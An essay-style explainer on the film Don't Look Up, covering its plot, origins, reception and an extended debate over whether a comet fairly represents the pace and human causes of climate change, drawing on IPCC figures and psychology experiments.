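# Don't Look Up and the comet as an allegory for ignored climate and AI warnings

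## What is Don't Look Up, and why does it use a comet?

*Don't Look Up* is an American comedy film about two astronomers who discover a comet on course to hit the Earth and cannot persuade anyone in power to deal with it. Adam McKay wrote and directed it, from a story he developed with the journalist David Sirota. Netflix released it in a limited number of cinemas on 10 December 2021 and on its streaming service two weeks later. The film satirizes politicians, television, the technology business, celebrities and the public that follows them. It is also an allegory for climate change, which the characters barely mention. Most of the later dispute over the film concerns its use of a comet to represent a warming climate.

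### The plot

Kate Dibiasky (Jennifer Lawrence), a doctoral student in astronomy at Michigan State University, discovers a comet. Her supervisor, Randall Mindy (Leonardo DiCaprio), calculates that it will hit Earth. *'Don't Look Up' Is the Perfect Satire for Our Current Moment* (Sherman, 2021) gives the time remaining as six months and 14 days. The comet is six to nine kilometres across, large enough to cause a mass extinction. Teddy Oglethorpe (Rob Morgan), who heads NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, confirms the result and takes the two astronomers to the White House. The office is real and looks for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth.

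President Janie Orlean (Meryl Streep) is preoccupied with other matters. Democracy Now!'s *Don't Look Up* includes the full exchange, in which Mindy puts the chance of impact at 99.78%. The president's son and chief of staff, Jason (Jonah Hill), is relieved that it is not 100%, and Orlean proposes to call it 70% and move on. She decides to "sit tight and assess".

So the astronomers go to the press. They appear on *The Daily Rip*, a morning show, after an item on a pop star's break-up, and a stage manager tells them to keep it light. One host, Jack Bremmer (Tyler Perry), asks whether the comet could hit his ex-wife's house in New Jersey. Dibiasky loses her temper, shouts that everyone is going to die and walks out, and people mock her online. Bremmer's co-host, Brie Evantee (Cate Blanchett), says the handsome astronomer can come back any time but the yelling lady is less welcome. The *New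 York Herald* also runs the story, but loses interest when few people read the article and the White House disputes some details.

Orlean changes course only to distract from a sex scandal involving her and her Supreme Court nominee. She announces a mission to deflect the comet with nuclear weapons, but calls the rockets back after a successful launch because Peter Isherwell (Mark Rylance), the billionaire head of the phone company BASH and one of her biggest donors, has found that the comet contains rare-earth elements and other material that he values at $30 trillion. He wants to break up the comet with his own machines and recover the pieces from the ocean. No independent scientist has reviewed the method. Mindy becomes the president's science adviser, promotes the plan on television and begins an affair with Evantee. Dibiasky campaigns against it until the administration threatens her,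 then goes home and takes a job in a shop.

By the time the comet is visible in the night sky, Mindy has broken with the administration. He, Dibiasky and Oglethorpe start a campaign telling people to "Just Look Up". Orlean gives her supporters the opposite slogan, "Don't Look Up". Russia, India and China prepare their own deflection mission, but it explodes at launch, and BASH's machines also fail. Orlean, Isherwell and other rich passengers escape on a spaceship. Mindy turns down a place on it and spends his last evening at dinner with his family, Dibiasky and Oglethorpe. The comet hits the sea off Chile. In a scene during the credits, set 22,740 years later, the passengers reach another planet, where a large birdlike animal eats Orlean.

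### Where the comet came from

McKay had long wanted to make a film about climate change but could not find a form for it. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that he had thought the crisis was 50 or 80 years off until he read a UN climate report and David Wallace-Wells's book *The Uninhabitable Earth*. He then went through about five ideas, some of which he described to Roberts (2022) in *"Don't Look Up" director Adam McKay on the challenges of making movies*. One was an epic without dialogue, set three or four centuries from now, in which two teenagers cross a flooded Chicago. Another was about a war against the last nations and companies that refuse to stop burning carbon. A third began with submarines fighting over oil under the Arctic. McKay worried that audiences would see such a film as just another dystopia and feel no connection to their own lives. Roberts added that films of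 that kind usually start after the apocalypse, so viewers learn little about how it happened. Sirota told Democracy Now! that McKay specifically did not want to make a *Mad Max*, the film series about survivors in a ruined desert world.

About three years before the release, McKay and Sirota were complaining to each other about how little attention the news gave to the climate. Sirota said it was as if a giant comet were about to hit Earth and no one cared, McKay recalled in WUWM's *Adam McKay talks new doomsday satire movie, 'Don't Look Up'* (2021). (In other accounts, Sirota mentioned an asteroid, or the 1998 disaster film *Armageddon* with an indifferent public.) McKay laughed, but the line still bothered him a couple of weeks later, and he called Sirota and said this was the film. They began trading scenes. Sirota, too, thought it obvious that if anything were heading for Earth, some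 corporation would look for a way to profit from it. McKay told Roberts that he knew they had a movie once they had the idea of a mission called off for profit.

McKay has given several reasons for liking the comet. He told The New Republic that he did not want to reach only people who already agreed with the environmental movement, and that the premise was a "big, wide-open door". It also let him be funny, and he thinks a crowd cannot laugh together without some shared sense of what is real. His third reason is that audiences know the routine of the disaster movie, in which a scientist makes the discovery, somebody tells the White House and everyone gets to work. Gohd (2021), in *'Don't Look Up' director Adam McKay talks comets, climate change and total disaster*, quotes him imagining that the astronomers would now wait all day to see the president. McKay did not mean the comet to be a good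 disguise, and calls it "Clark Kent-level", after the glasses that conceal Superman.

He stated his purpose most clearly in an interview with Brangham, Davenport and Thoet for the PBS NewsHour: the film is "not really about the threat. It's about our reaction to it." Sirota made the same distinction when Hiar (2022), in *Meet the Bernie vet and comet hunter behind 'Don't Look Up'*, asked him about critics who found the analogy simplistic. "A comet is not climate change," he answered, explaining that the allegory was meant to show the biggest obstacles to climate action, not to represent all of the science or the unequal effects. He thereby concedes much of the most common objection, that a comet is far too quick to stand for climate change.

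In *Adam McKay sticks to his vision and blows up the world*, McKay (2022) recalled receiving half a dozen refusals within a day of sending out the script. One executive loved it but could not make it unless the ending changed, and McKay would not change it. After decades of Hollywood rescues, he wanted to show that happy conclusions "are not guaranteed without characters actually, you know, doing something". He suspected that people were watching the climate like a film audience waiting for the third act. McKay said that viewers at the first test screening liked the ending best.

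He gave different hopes for the film in different interviews. He told NPR that he wanted people to make the climate their first priority. He told Gohd that he did not expect to change minds on a grand scale and would be happy if viewers saw the distractions and the profit motive "just a little bit better".

### Why slow harm is hard to film

In his earlier outlines, McKay had trouble with what the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls slow violence, harm that builds up so gradually and out of sight that people seldom see it as violence. HVL's *Rob Nixon*, a short account from a Norwegian university, traces the idea to Johan Galtung's "structural violence", which comes from inequalities of power and has no single perpetrator. In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, Nixon counts climate change among his examples, along with farm nitrates that drift down the Mississippi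 to the Gulf. Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, treats this as a problem of storytelling as well as politics, because such disasters are anonymous and "star nobody". A conventional film needs a person to follow and an event to wait for, and a villain helps. Greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, furnaces and fields, many of the people they harm are not yet born, and a given flood or heatwave might have happened anyway in a milder form. A camera can't capture climate change itself at any one moment. A comet is easier to build a film around because someone discovers it, anyone can see it, and it will kill everyone on a known date.

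Few film-makers tried to solve the problem in the years before *Don't Look Up*. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Is the Backdrop to Our Lives* describes a "climate reality check", devised by researchers and the story consultancy Good Energy, which tests whether climate change exists in a film and whether a character knows it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hollywood movies rarely reflect climate change crisis* reports that fewer than 10% of 250 films from 2013 to 2022 passed, and that fewer than 4% mentioned the subject in two or more scenes. *Justice League* passed because Aquaman mentions rising oceans. By 2026, five of the 16 eligible Oscar-nominated films passed, according to Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026). The check looks for climate change by name, so it is poorly suited to allegories, but it does show how rarely films addressed climate change when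 McKay started.

Directors give reasons such as gaps in their scientific knowledge and fear of putting off part of the audience. McKay gave a less forgiving explanation in *The Carbon Brief Interview* (Hickman, 2024). He argued that culture follows money, and that people whose income and standing depend on the present economy would rather not look closely at its effect on the climate.

### The allegory, part by part

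The table pairs the film's main elements with their counterparts in climate politics and, where they exist, in the COVID-19 pandemic.

| In the film | In climate politics | In the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The comet | Climate change, as a physical fact that no opinion can alter | The virus |
| Kate Dibiasky | Scientists and activists who speak bluntly and lose their hearing | Scientists who met with abuse for their warnings |
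| Randall Mindy | Scientists who try to work from inside government and television | Official experts such as Anthony Fauci |
| President Orlean | Leaders who delay, with an eye on donors and elections | Leaders who played politics with the virus |
| *The Daily Rip* and the *New York Herald* | Commercial news media, in particular *Morning Joe* and the *New York Times* | Broadcasters who wanted the news kept cheerful |
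| Peter Isherwell | Technology billionaires who offer to save the world at a profit | Drug companies with vaccine patents (a loose fit) |
| The cancelled mission and the mining plan | Oil companies' turn away from climate action; profitable technical fixes | The fight over cheap access to vaccines (a loose fit) |
| "Don't Look Up" | Climate denial | Denial of the virus; hostility to masks and vaccines |
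| The escape ship | The hope of settling other planets | None |

Some of these pairings come from the film's makers and others from viewers. Sirota told Jefferson (2022), in *David Sirota*, that the two astronomers represent two parts of the human brain. Dibiasky is the honest part, which sounds the alarm, gets frustrated and more or less gives up. Mindy sees the same science but tries to make a broken system work while enjoying the fame, until he finds that he cannot have both. Sirota told Democracy Now! that Isherwell is an amalgam of technology oligarchs whose proposals for saving society tend to enrich them. In Current Affairs' *How 'Don't Look Up' Powerfully Exposed the Absurdity of Climate Inaction*, McKay said that the president has some of Clinton and some of George W. Bush in her, while most of the Trump is in her son. The media counterparts are easier to spot because the *Herald*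 and *The Daily Rip* have logos much like those of the *New York Times* and *Morning Joe*, as Time noted.

McKay and his interpreters read the mining plan differently. When The New Republic's interviewer asked whether he had carbon capture in mind, McKay answered that the plot refers to the late 1970s, when oil companies knew about the climate and looked briefly as if they might act, before the profit motive "stops the mission". Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, sees a parallel with geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, and with the wish for a solution that spares everyone the hard part. The plan reminded Time's writer of the corporate climate programmes that American officials promote when they cannot pass laws. Isherwell's scheme fits both McKay's account of a remedy that business abandoned and the other two writers' idea of a remedy that business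 sells, because it stops a mission that might have worked and replaces it with an untested one. McKay does not oppose technology as such, and told The New Republic that carbon removal would have to be part of the answer, once companies stop using it as an excuse.

Some details in the film don't stand for anything. A general at the White House charges the astronomers for snacks that turn out to be free, and Dibiasky keeps bringing it up. Some viewers have suggested that the general represents the military-industrial complex, but McKay told Roberts that he wrote the joke as the sort of thing that sticks in your head and distracts you.

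The comet is a larger threat than climate change. It is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, which is why people such as the physicist Max Tegmark later saw the film as a picture of AI. McKay describes climate change in nearly the same terms, as "the collapse of the livable atmosphere". Time's writer admired the film but thought climate change was unlikely to end civilisation altogether in the way the comet does. A viewer can accept McKay's satire of politicians and broadcasters while doubting his estimate of the danger.

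### The pandemic

Many viewers took the film to be about COVID-19, but McKay had written the script in December 2019. The pandemic reached the United States while his team was scouting locations in Boston, and work on the film stopped. He told the World Economic Forum that he watched as "beat after beat in the movie came true", and for a while he was not sure that he would make the film. Mindy's resemblance to Fauci, the American government's best-known adviser on the virus, is accidental, because McKay had not heard of him when he wrote the part. A moment similar to the morning-show scene occurred on Brazilian television before the film came out. In December 2020 the microbiologist Natália Pasternak, live on TV Cultura, criticised a report that urged Brazilians to face the pandemic with "lightness".

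McKay had thought of the film as being about the climate, but the delay changed his view, and after talking with his actors he saw it as a film about how people handle a threat. From test screenings and social media, he estimated that 60 to 65% of viewers think of the climate straight away and another 25 to 35% think of Covid, with some overlap. This is his impression, not a survey result, but it suggests that the climate allegory was about as easy to recognize as he intended.

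The satire deserves credit for fitting a crisis McKay had not foreseen, since he can hardly have tailored the scenes to it. But the looseness that made this possible also means viewers can learn very little from the film about any one crisis. Sherman writes that the film would still work if the comet were replaced with Covid, climate change or gun violence, and McKay is happy to add the decline of American democracy.

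### Audience and awards

Viewers spent 111.03 million hours on *Don't Look Up* over its opening weekend, and it entered the top ten in 94 countries, according to Netflix's *Top 10 Week of Dec 20*. They watched it for another 152.29 million hours the following week, a record for the service. The next film on that week's list had 21.31 million hours (Netflix, *Global Top 10*, 2022). After 28 days the total was 359.78 million hours, which ShortList ranked just behind the action comedy *Red Notice*. Netflix now ranks films by "views", the hours watched in their first 91 days divided by the running time. By that measure, *Don't Look Up* has 171.4 million views and was fourth among Netflix's films in November 2025 (Lee, *Have You Watched All of Netflix's Top 10 Most Popular Movies?*, 2025).

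Critics were much less enthusiastic than audiences. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 56% of 305 reviews were favourable, against an audience score of 78% in January 2022. Metacritic's weighted average was 49 out of 100. Reviewers repeatedly complained that the film is smug. It still received four Academy Award nominations, for best picture, original screenplay, film editing and original score, but won none. The Writers Guild of America gave McKay and Sirota its award for best original screenplay.

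## Does a comet misrepresent the pace of climate change?

Several reviewers thought the allegory failed because, as Sirota conceded, a comet is not climate change. Charles Bramesco, who reviewed the film for the Guardian in December 2021, called the metaphor "rather ill-suited". He argued that much of the public's indifference to climate change and doubt about it comes from how gradual it is, without the clear deadline that a comet has.

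If Bramesco is right about the indifference, the comet is a worse choice than an ordinary scientific error. McKay wanted to show why people neglect a danger. If they neglect climate change largely because it is slow and has no set date, a story about a fast danger with a date leaves out the main part of the explanation. It is a bit like explaining why ordinary people don't save for old age with a story about a fool who won't pay a bill due on Friday. A viewer who accepts the comet as a stand-in for climate change may conclude that everyone who is slow to act is a fool or a crook.

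Others made much the same complaint. The reviewer for the environmental magazine Grist wrote that a collapse one or two generations away does not frighten people the way a visible comet would. The reviewer for the business site Quartz called climate change a "slow-motion catastrophe" that feels vague and far off until your own house burns down or washes away. The astrophysicist Rebecca Oppenheimer went furthest, in Scientific American's *Hollywood Can Take On Science Denial*. McKay had explained his intention at a screening for scientists that she attended, and she applauded it but thought he had not achieved it. She wrote that global warming has no date "six months or 600 years from now" on which the last human being will die. She saw the film as being about planetary defence and found it accurate on that subject. She also loved its mockery of people who deny science.

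These complaints conflate differences in speed, in certainty, and in whether damage comes all at once or by degrees. The comet matches climate change poorly on speed, fairly well on some kinds of certainty, and worst on whether damage comes by degrees.

### Speed and certainty

Mindy and Dibiasky have a little over six months between the comet's discovery and its impact. Climate change unfolds over much longer periods. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, expected the sea to keep rising for centuries to millennia because the deep ocean will keep warming and the ice sheets will keep melting. Burning coal today therefore contributes to floods that will happen after everyone now alive has died. Over the next 2,000 years, the IPCC projected a rise of 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5°C and 19 to 22 metres at 5°C, though it had low confidence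 in these numbers.

Climate change is also slow enough for people to get used to it. They judge what weather is normal from the past two to eight years, according to research described in a later Grist article, so they compare a warming climate with a recent past that had already warmed. Psychologists call this "shifting baselines". Rachit Dubey, who studies communication at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the magazine that disasters may keep escalating in the background but never fast enough to make people stop what they are doing. American weather disasters cost more than $180 billion in 2024, yet climate change ranked near the bottom of 22 issues in a Gallup poll before that year's presidential election. Nobody in the film has time to get used to the comet, so McKay cannot satirize this habit.

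The objection about certainty is weaker, because it depends on which climate claim is compared with the comet. Mindy's 99.78% is the probability of a single event. The closest match in climate science is the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet, and it is a good one. Quartz puts scientific agreement on that finding at over 99%, though agreement is not a probability. It also lists the scene in which the president haggles over the percentage among the things the film gets right. Scientists cannot predict a flood in a particular town in a given year with anything like that certainty.

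That second kind of certainty may matter more for getting people to act. Columbia Business School gives the example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their two-digit year counters rolled over at the end of 1999. Everyone knew the date, and governments and companies spent some $300 to $500 billion on repairs beforehand. Y2K is a real example of a technical warning with a fixed date that leaders took seriously, but one case can't establish a rule, and Y2K also had a known repair.

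### What one year's emissions add

Unlike a comet, which either hits Earth or misses it, warming can be more or less severe. The IPCC found that global temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have emitted since the industrial era began. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

Past emissions offer a rough check. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* puts total carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2019 at about 2,400 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that comes to 1.08°C of warming, close to the best estimate of 1.07°C for the warming people had caused by 2010–2019. The match is this close partly by luck, because warming from other greenhouse gases happened to roughly cancel the cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air.

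For the current year, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes. Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 billion of that, and changes in land use such as deforestation for the other 5.1 billion. Fossil emissions fell slightly, partly because the Iran conflict cut the use of oil. The total is still a record, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), because emissions from land use rose, and scientists find those harder to estimate. The year's contribution to warming is therefore

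43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C,

or between 0.012 and 0.027°C across the IPCC's likely range. The table applies the same rule to some other amounts.

| Emissions | Billion tonnes of CO2 | Warming, best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months and 14 days at the 2026 rate | 23 | 0.01°C | 0.006–0.015°C |
| All of 2026 | 43.3 | 0.02°C | 0.012–0.027°C |
| What remains before 1.5°C | 150 | 0.07°C | 0.04–0.09°C |
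| Five years at the 2026 rate | 217 | 0.10°C | 0.06–0.14°C |
| 1850 to 2019 | 2,400 | 1.08°C | 0.65–1.51°C |

The real world warms by about a hundredth of a degree in the time McKay's comet takes to arrive. If every country halved its emissions for a year, that would avoid about the same amount of warming, far too little for anyone to notice. Harm grows with temperature, though not necessarily in exact proportion. The IPCC expects changes in heat, rain and drought to be more widespread at 2°C than at 1.5°C, and even more widespread beyond that.

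These numbers support the objection better than any of the reviewers' remarks about psychology. When President Orlean decides to "sit tight and assess", she is using up a short, fixed supply of time, and her recklessness is obvious. When a real president puts off climate policy for a year, the delay adds about 0.02°C of warming if every other country does the same. She can put it off again the next year for the same reason, and so can her successor. No single delay looks like a catastrophe, but five add up to a tenth of a degree. The film has no equivalent of this gradual accumulation, in which nearly harmless delays become very harmful in total.

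### When it is too late

With a comet, there is an exact point after which it is too late to act. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a planetary defence paper based on the film's scenario, considers a comet 10 kilometres across with six months of warning. In theory, nuclear charges that bore into the comet before exploding could break it up. They would have to leave the Earth five months before impact and reach the comet one month before impact, and the explosion would have to push the pieces apart at 5 metres per second.

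A rough calculation that ignores gravity shows why the month matters. In 30 days a fragment moving outward at that speed travels about 13,000 kilometres, twice the radius of the Earth, so most of the debris goes past. If the charges arrive only two weeks before the impact, the fragments have time to spread about 6,000 kilometres. That is less than the Earth's radius, so nearly all of them still hit. Somewhere in between is a last useful day, which an engineer could work out. (A half-successful mission would leave some fragments on course, so even a real comet is a little less all-or-nothing than McKay's.)

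Whether it is too late to act on climate change depends on the goal. It is too late to keep the climate of 1850, and the Quartz reviewer pointed out that no one will ever be able to push a button and return nature to its state before the warming. It will soon be too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, since the Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit only 150 billion more tonnes of CO2 within that limit, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. But the next 150 billion tonnes after that would add roughly another 0.07°C, the same as the first, so a government that misses the target has as much reason to cut emissions as it had before. According to the IPCC, the warming that people cause will stop only when their net CO2 emissions reach zero, whatever the temperature is by then.

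The reviewer for Grist objected to the film's last act for this reason. By the time Mindy and his friends are begging people to look up, doing so is obviously useless, whereas the climate's fate is "not yet sealed" and there are many more chances to change it than a single space mission. Mindy's last dinner is moving, and it is a sensible choice for him because he has nothing left to try. The Quartz reviewer also enjoyed the scene, and thought that its lesson, to turn off your phone and have a good meal with your family, applies equally to climate change. That may be good general advice for bad times, but it is wrong about where climate policy stands, and a viewer who applied it to the climate would give up too early.

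### Smaller meteorites, every day

Some people who work on climate suggested changes to the comet metaphor. Erika Spanger (2022), in *Climate Scientists on 'Don't Look Up'*, proposed that climate change is more like smaller meteorites hitting your town every day and getting bigger and more frequent. Spanger directs climate analytics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. She liked the film very much and called it "inaccurate, not wrong". She also borrowed an image from Adam Levy, in which climate change is like being punched in the face. Shielding your face makes sense, and you will have to live with the bruises, but mainly you want the punching to stop.

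The meteorites are a better match for the science. The damage has already started, it comes bit by bit, and there is no date after which all is lost. Every tenth of a degree matters, as Spanger says, and by the arithmetic above the world now warms by that much about every five years. The IPCC also projects that particular hazards will become more frequent. At more than half of the world's tide gauges, it expects extreme sea levels that used to occur once a century to occur at least once a year by 2100. In a letter to Physics World, the British astronomer Martin Rees wrote that real impacts from space, by contrast, did not worry him because their rate is "calculable, small and not increasing".

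As a film premise, though, Spanger's image has the same problem that made McKay's earlier outlines fail. Daily meteorites provide no discovery scene and no third act. The town would also get used to them. After a few years, people would consider one crater a week normal and complain only if there were more, much as people now judge a hot summer against the last few summers. A filmmaker could satirize that and answer Bramesco's objection, but the result would be very different from McKay's film.

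### Replies to the objection

McKay's defence, that the film is about the reaction and not the threat, persuaded many scientists. One climate scientist wrote in the Irish Examiner's *I'm a climate scientist* that the film is about how humanity is responding to climate breakdown, not how it would respond to a comet. Another, Gavin Schmidt, wrote on the blog RealClimate that the satire "transcends the specifics".

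The film contains almost no climate science, so this is a good answer to anyone who complains that it gets the science wrong. But it doesn't adequately answer Bramesco, who also argues that people's reactions depend on the kind of threat they face. You can't replace a slow danger with a fast one and assume that people will otherwise respond the same way.

A better reply treats the swap as deliberate. According to Sherman, the film's starting question is whether politicians would act on an apocalypse as visible and tactile as a comet. On this reading, McKay removes slowness and vagueness to see what else stops people from acting. The obstacles he finds include a president worried about her nominee, television hosts who want to keep things light, and a donor who wants the minerals. G. Retriever, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"*, saw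 in the film a social dynamic that makes it impossible for people to focus collectively on even very straightforward problems. If people would ignore even a comet, the slowness of climate change can't be the whole reason they ignore it.

The logic is sound, but McKay made up the evidence. Nobody has ignored a comet on course for the Earth, and in the few precedents, people took the threat seriously. The Grist reviewer describes how Jérôme Lalande, an eighteenth-century French astronomer, catalogued comets that might hit the Earth and noted, late in the catalogue, that the odds were very low. The press reported the danger but not the odds, and people panicked. A friend of the reviewer's who studies the history of science called the film the same story in reverse. Y2K also counts against McKay's premise that people would ignore the threat. The Quartz reviewer thought governments would already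 have dealt with climate change if it were as straightforward as blowing up a comet.

The pandemic is the obvious example to support the reply, because it was a fast, visible danger that people still handled badly. Ryan Avent, in *Look up*, thought many viewers would find that the film worked best as an indictment of the response to COVID-19. He also thought that reading it as a story about any one calamity slightly misses the point, which he took to be his country's declining ability to take serious things seriously. The virus killed people within weeks, and politicians and broadcasters still played it down. So the modest version of the reply succeeds, and slowness is not the whole explanation. The film can't help anyone decide how much slowness does explain, because McKay removed it from the story.

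In Slow Boring's *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*, Matthew Yglesias concluded instead that the film worked very well as a lesson about comets themselves, and about other risks that, "unlike climate change", arrive suddenly and do massive harm. He advised viewers to ignore the film-makers and watch it that way.

### Tipping points

Defenders of the comet can also question whether climate change is so gradual. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest, changes abruptly or irreversibly, so that a small push has a very large effect. Scientists at first thought that these thresholds lay above 5°C of warming, but more recent reports put some of them as low as 1 to 2°C (Formanski, Pein and colleagues, 2022, *Tipping points ahead?*).

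The IPCC was more guarded in 2021. It had high confidence that abrupt changes, such as much faster melting in Antarctica or forest dieback, "cannot be ruled out", and that low-likelihood disasters become more probable as the planet warms. It thought the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, was very likely to weaken this century, and had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. A collapse would very likely shift the tropical rain belt southward, weaken the African and Asian monsoons and dry out Europe.

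Tipping points support part of the allegory. They make it wrong to describe climate change as a smooth slope with plenty of time to adjust, and they mean it can become too late to save particular things, such as an ice sheet. But climate change still differs from a comet. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, so nobody can announce a date. There are also several of them, and a world that had passed one would still have good reason to avoid the next. Even the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, though terrible, would be far from killing everyone on Earth. Spanger is about right to describe a climate that keeps changing, rapidly or slowly, "punctuated by critical tipping points".

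### Do people worry more about abrupt change?

Bramesco's objection assumes that a gradual threat fails to alarm people and that a sudden one would alarm them more. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, though none of the experiments here used a comet as the threat.

Formanski and colleagues ran an online experiment in June and July 2020 with 381 people, nearly all of them German. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read that unchecked emissions would raise the temperature at a constant rate, and watched an animated graph of a line rising straight. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched the line curve steeply upward. A third group read a short text that did not describe how warming would progress, and the fourth read nothing.

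People who had seen the curve understood the message about thresholds. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood of abrupt changes at 5.57, compared with 4.81 among people who had seen the straight line. But the curve made no difference to how dangerous they thought climate change was. The average score for perceived risk was 5.67 with the curve, 5.64 with the straight line and 5.62 in each of the other groups. The researchers calculated that the data were about 80 times as probable if the presentation made no difference as if it made one. People who had just read about tipping points still described climate change as a danger that kills people one at a time rather than many at once. They also felt no more helpless, although some critics of tipping-point warnings had feared they would.

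Participants could also give away part of a €50 voucher they might win. Those who had seen either graph offered about €7 more to environmental groups than those who had read nothing, but the shape of the line didn't matter.

This is one study, and its participants were poorly suited to the test. Almost two thirds were in their twenties, most were women, and they were already very worried, so their worry had little room to grow. The graphs were abstract and showed no ice sheets or dates. The researchers add that in the summer of 2020, people had just learned about exponential curves from the pandemic.

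A more recent set of experiments came out differently. As a student at Princeton, Grace Liu learned from old newspapers and residents that the town's Lake Carnegie used to freeze reliably enough for skating and now rarely does. People missed the skating but did not necessarily connect its loss with climate change. Liu, Dubey and their colleagues then ran the experiments reported in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour.

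In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, researchers told participants about a fictional town. Some saw a chart of its winter temperatures, which rose gradually over the years, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data with matching trends and asked everyone how much climate change had affected the town. Across 799 people, those who saw the lake chart gave ratings 0.40 of a standard deviation higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had not seen the temperature chart. Grist reports that the result held when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature chart, and again when they used real data from towns in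 the United States and Europe.

In follow-up experiments with 398 people, the researchers asked whether the data contained a sudden shift and in which year it came. People who saw the lake chart were more likely to see a shift, and agreed more closely on the year, although there was no shift in the data. The researchers call this an "illusion" in which a gradual trend looks like a break when the only possible values are yes and no. Dubey's explanation, in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, is that a switch from "froze" to "didn't freeze" marks the end of something that used to happen, and so feels personal in a way that a slope does not.

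These results support Bramesco's claim about psychology. People thought the same amount of warming had less effect when it looked gradual. But they were rating the effect on one town, shortly after looking at one chart. *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves to later work whether such charts lead anyone to act, and acknowledges that an emotional connection to frozen lakes or lower mental effort may explain some of the difference. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no charts can convey urgency but usually lose some of the richness of the data.

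The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Formanski's team told people in general terms that abrupt change was coming to the planet, while Liu's team showed them that something familiar had already stopped happening in a particular place. Liu's approach worked better, and it is closer to Spanger's meteorites than to McKay's comet. It also suggests that communicators can overcome people's indifference to slow change without inventing a sudden catastrophe. An accurate chart of a lake may be enough, though it would leave viewers with a false idea of how suddenly the change came.

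### Borrowed deadlines

Campaigners and journalists have tried giving climate change a date as well. After an IPCC report in 2018, many news outlets announced that the world had 12 years, until 2030, to act. Some of the scientists who wrote the report disliked this and feared it would lead to despair. *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, from the University of Central Florida, summarizes an experiment in which Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested the deadline's effect on more than 1,000 Americans. One group read an article with the deadline, another read an article that presented the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, people who read about the deadline thought climate change was more severe, were more willing to make it a government priority, and felt more able to do something about it.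 People who read the refutation also felt more able to do something, but their support for political action did not increase. Since the control group read nothing, part of the effect may come from having just read about the climate.

The wording of a deadline also seems to matter. Özlem Tetik and David Faro compared headlines that gave a year with headlines that gave the time remaining, and King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that the second kind made people feel that time was counting down. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes their largest test, on about 20,000 readers of online news. Half saw a headline about drought by 2030, and half saw one about drought within seven years. The second headline drew 25% more engagement, though a click is a small act. Of the headlines that Tetik and Faro collected from the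 media, 93% used a date, so editors have mostly chosen the weaker form. McKay used the time remaining when he gave his astronomers six months and 14 days.

Climate deadlines may provoke "cry-wolf responses" and damage the credibility of climate science when the expected disaster fails to happen, according to a 2019 paper quoted in The Swaddle. Mindy does not face this risk because the comet arrives on the day he named. At the present rate of emissions, the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C will run out around 2030, the year given in many headlines, but little will visibly change when it does.

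## Does a comet hide who causes climate change and how it can be limited?

Several critics think the comet's lack of a human cause is a more serious fault than its pace. People cause climate change, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and can limit it by burning less, whereas nobody in the film caused the comet or can slow it down by living differently. If McKay had given the comet a century to arrive, with a few small fragments landing every year in the meantime, he would have met most of the complaints about pace but not this objection.

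### Nobody launched it

Brian Connelly made this objection at length in Avidly's *A Comet is Not a Metaphor* (2022). He starts from the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's point that humans unknowingly became a geological force through the same industrial growth that gave many of them their freedom. Climate change is therefore an unintended result of human action, while a comet has nothing to do with what humans do. When a film-maker replaces climate change with a comet, people no longer cause the problem and only respond to it. The outcome then depends only on whether the world can stop the comet and wants to, and not on how people travel, eat or heat their homes.

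Connelly points out that disaster films often work this way. In *The Day After Tomorrow* people only amplify a natural cycle, and in *2012* solar flares cause the disaster. Heidi Hart, writing for the European Center for Populism Studies, thinks dread about the planet is easier to narrate and to digest when humans did not cause the crisis. Her counterexample is *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire, in which a single rogue attack sets off an automatic Soviet doomsday machine. It is a good counterexample because the catastrophe is sudden and total, as McKay wanted his to be, but people cause it.

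Hiscott (2022), an admirer of the film, acknowledged in *Laughing in the face of danger* that no one set the comet on its course as a by-product of making money. She added that climate change is already affecting many of the people who contributed least to it, and that she would have liked to see more about this.

Connelly goes further than Hiscott. He thinks climate change requires a radical change in everyday life, and he dislikes Joe Biden's promise to make America a clean energy superpower because it would preserve the rest of modern life. At the last dinner Mindy, who grinds his own coffee beans, says that they really did have everything, and Connelly sees having everything as the problem.

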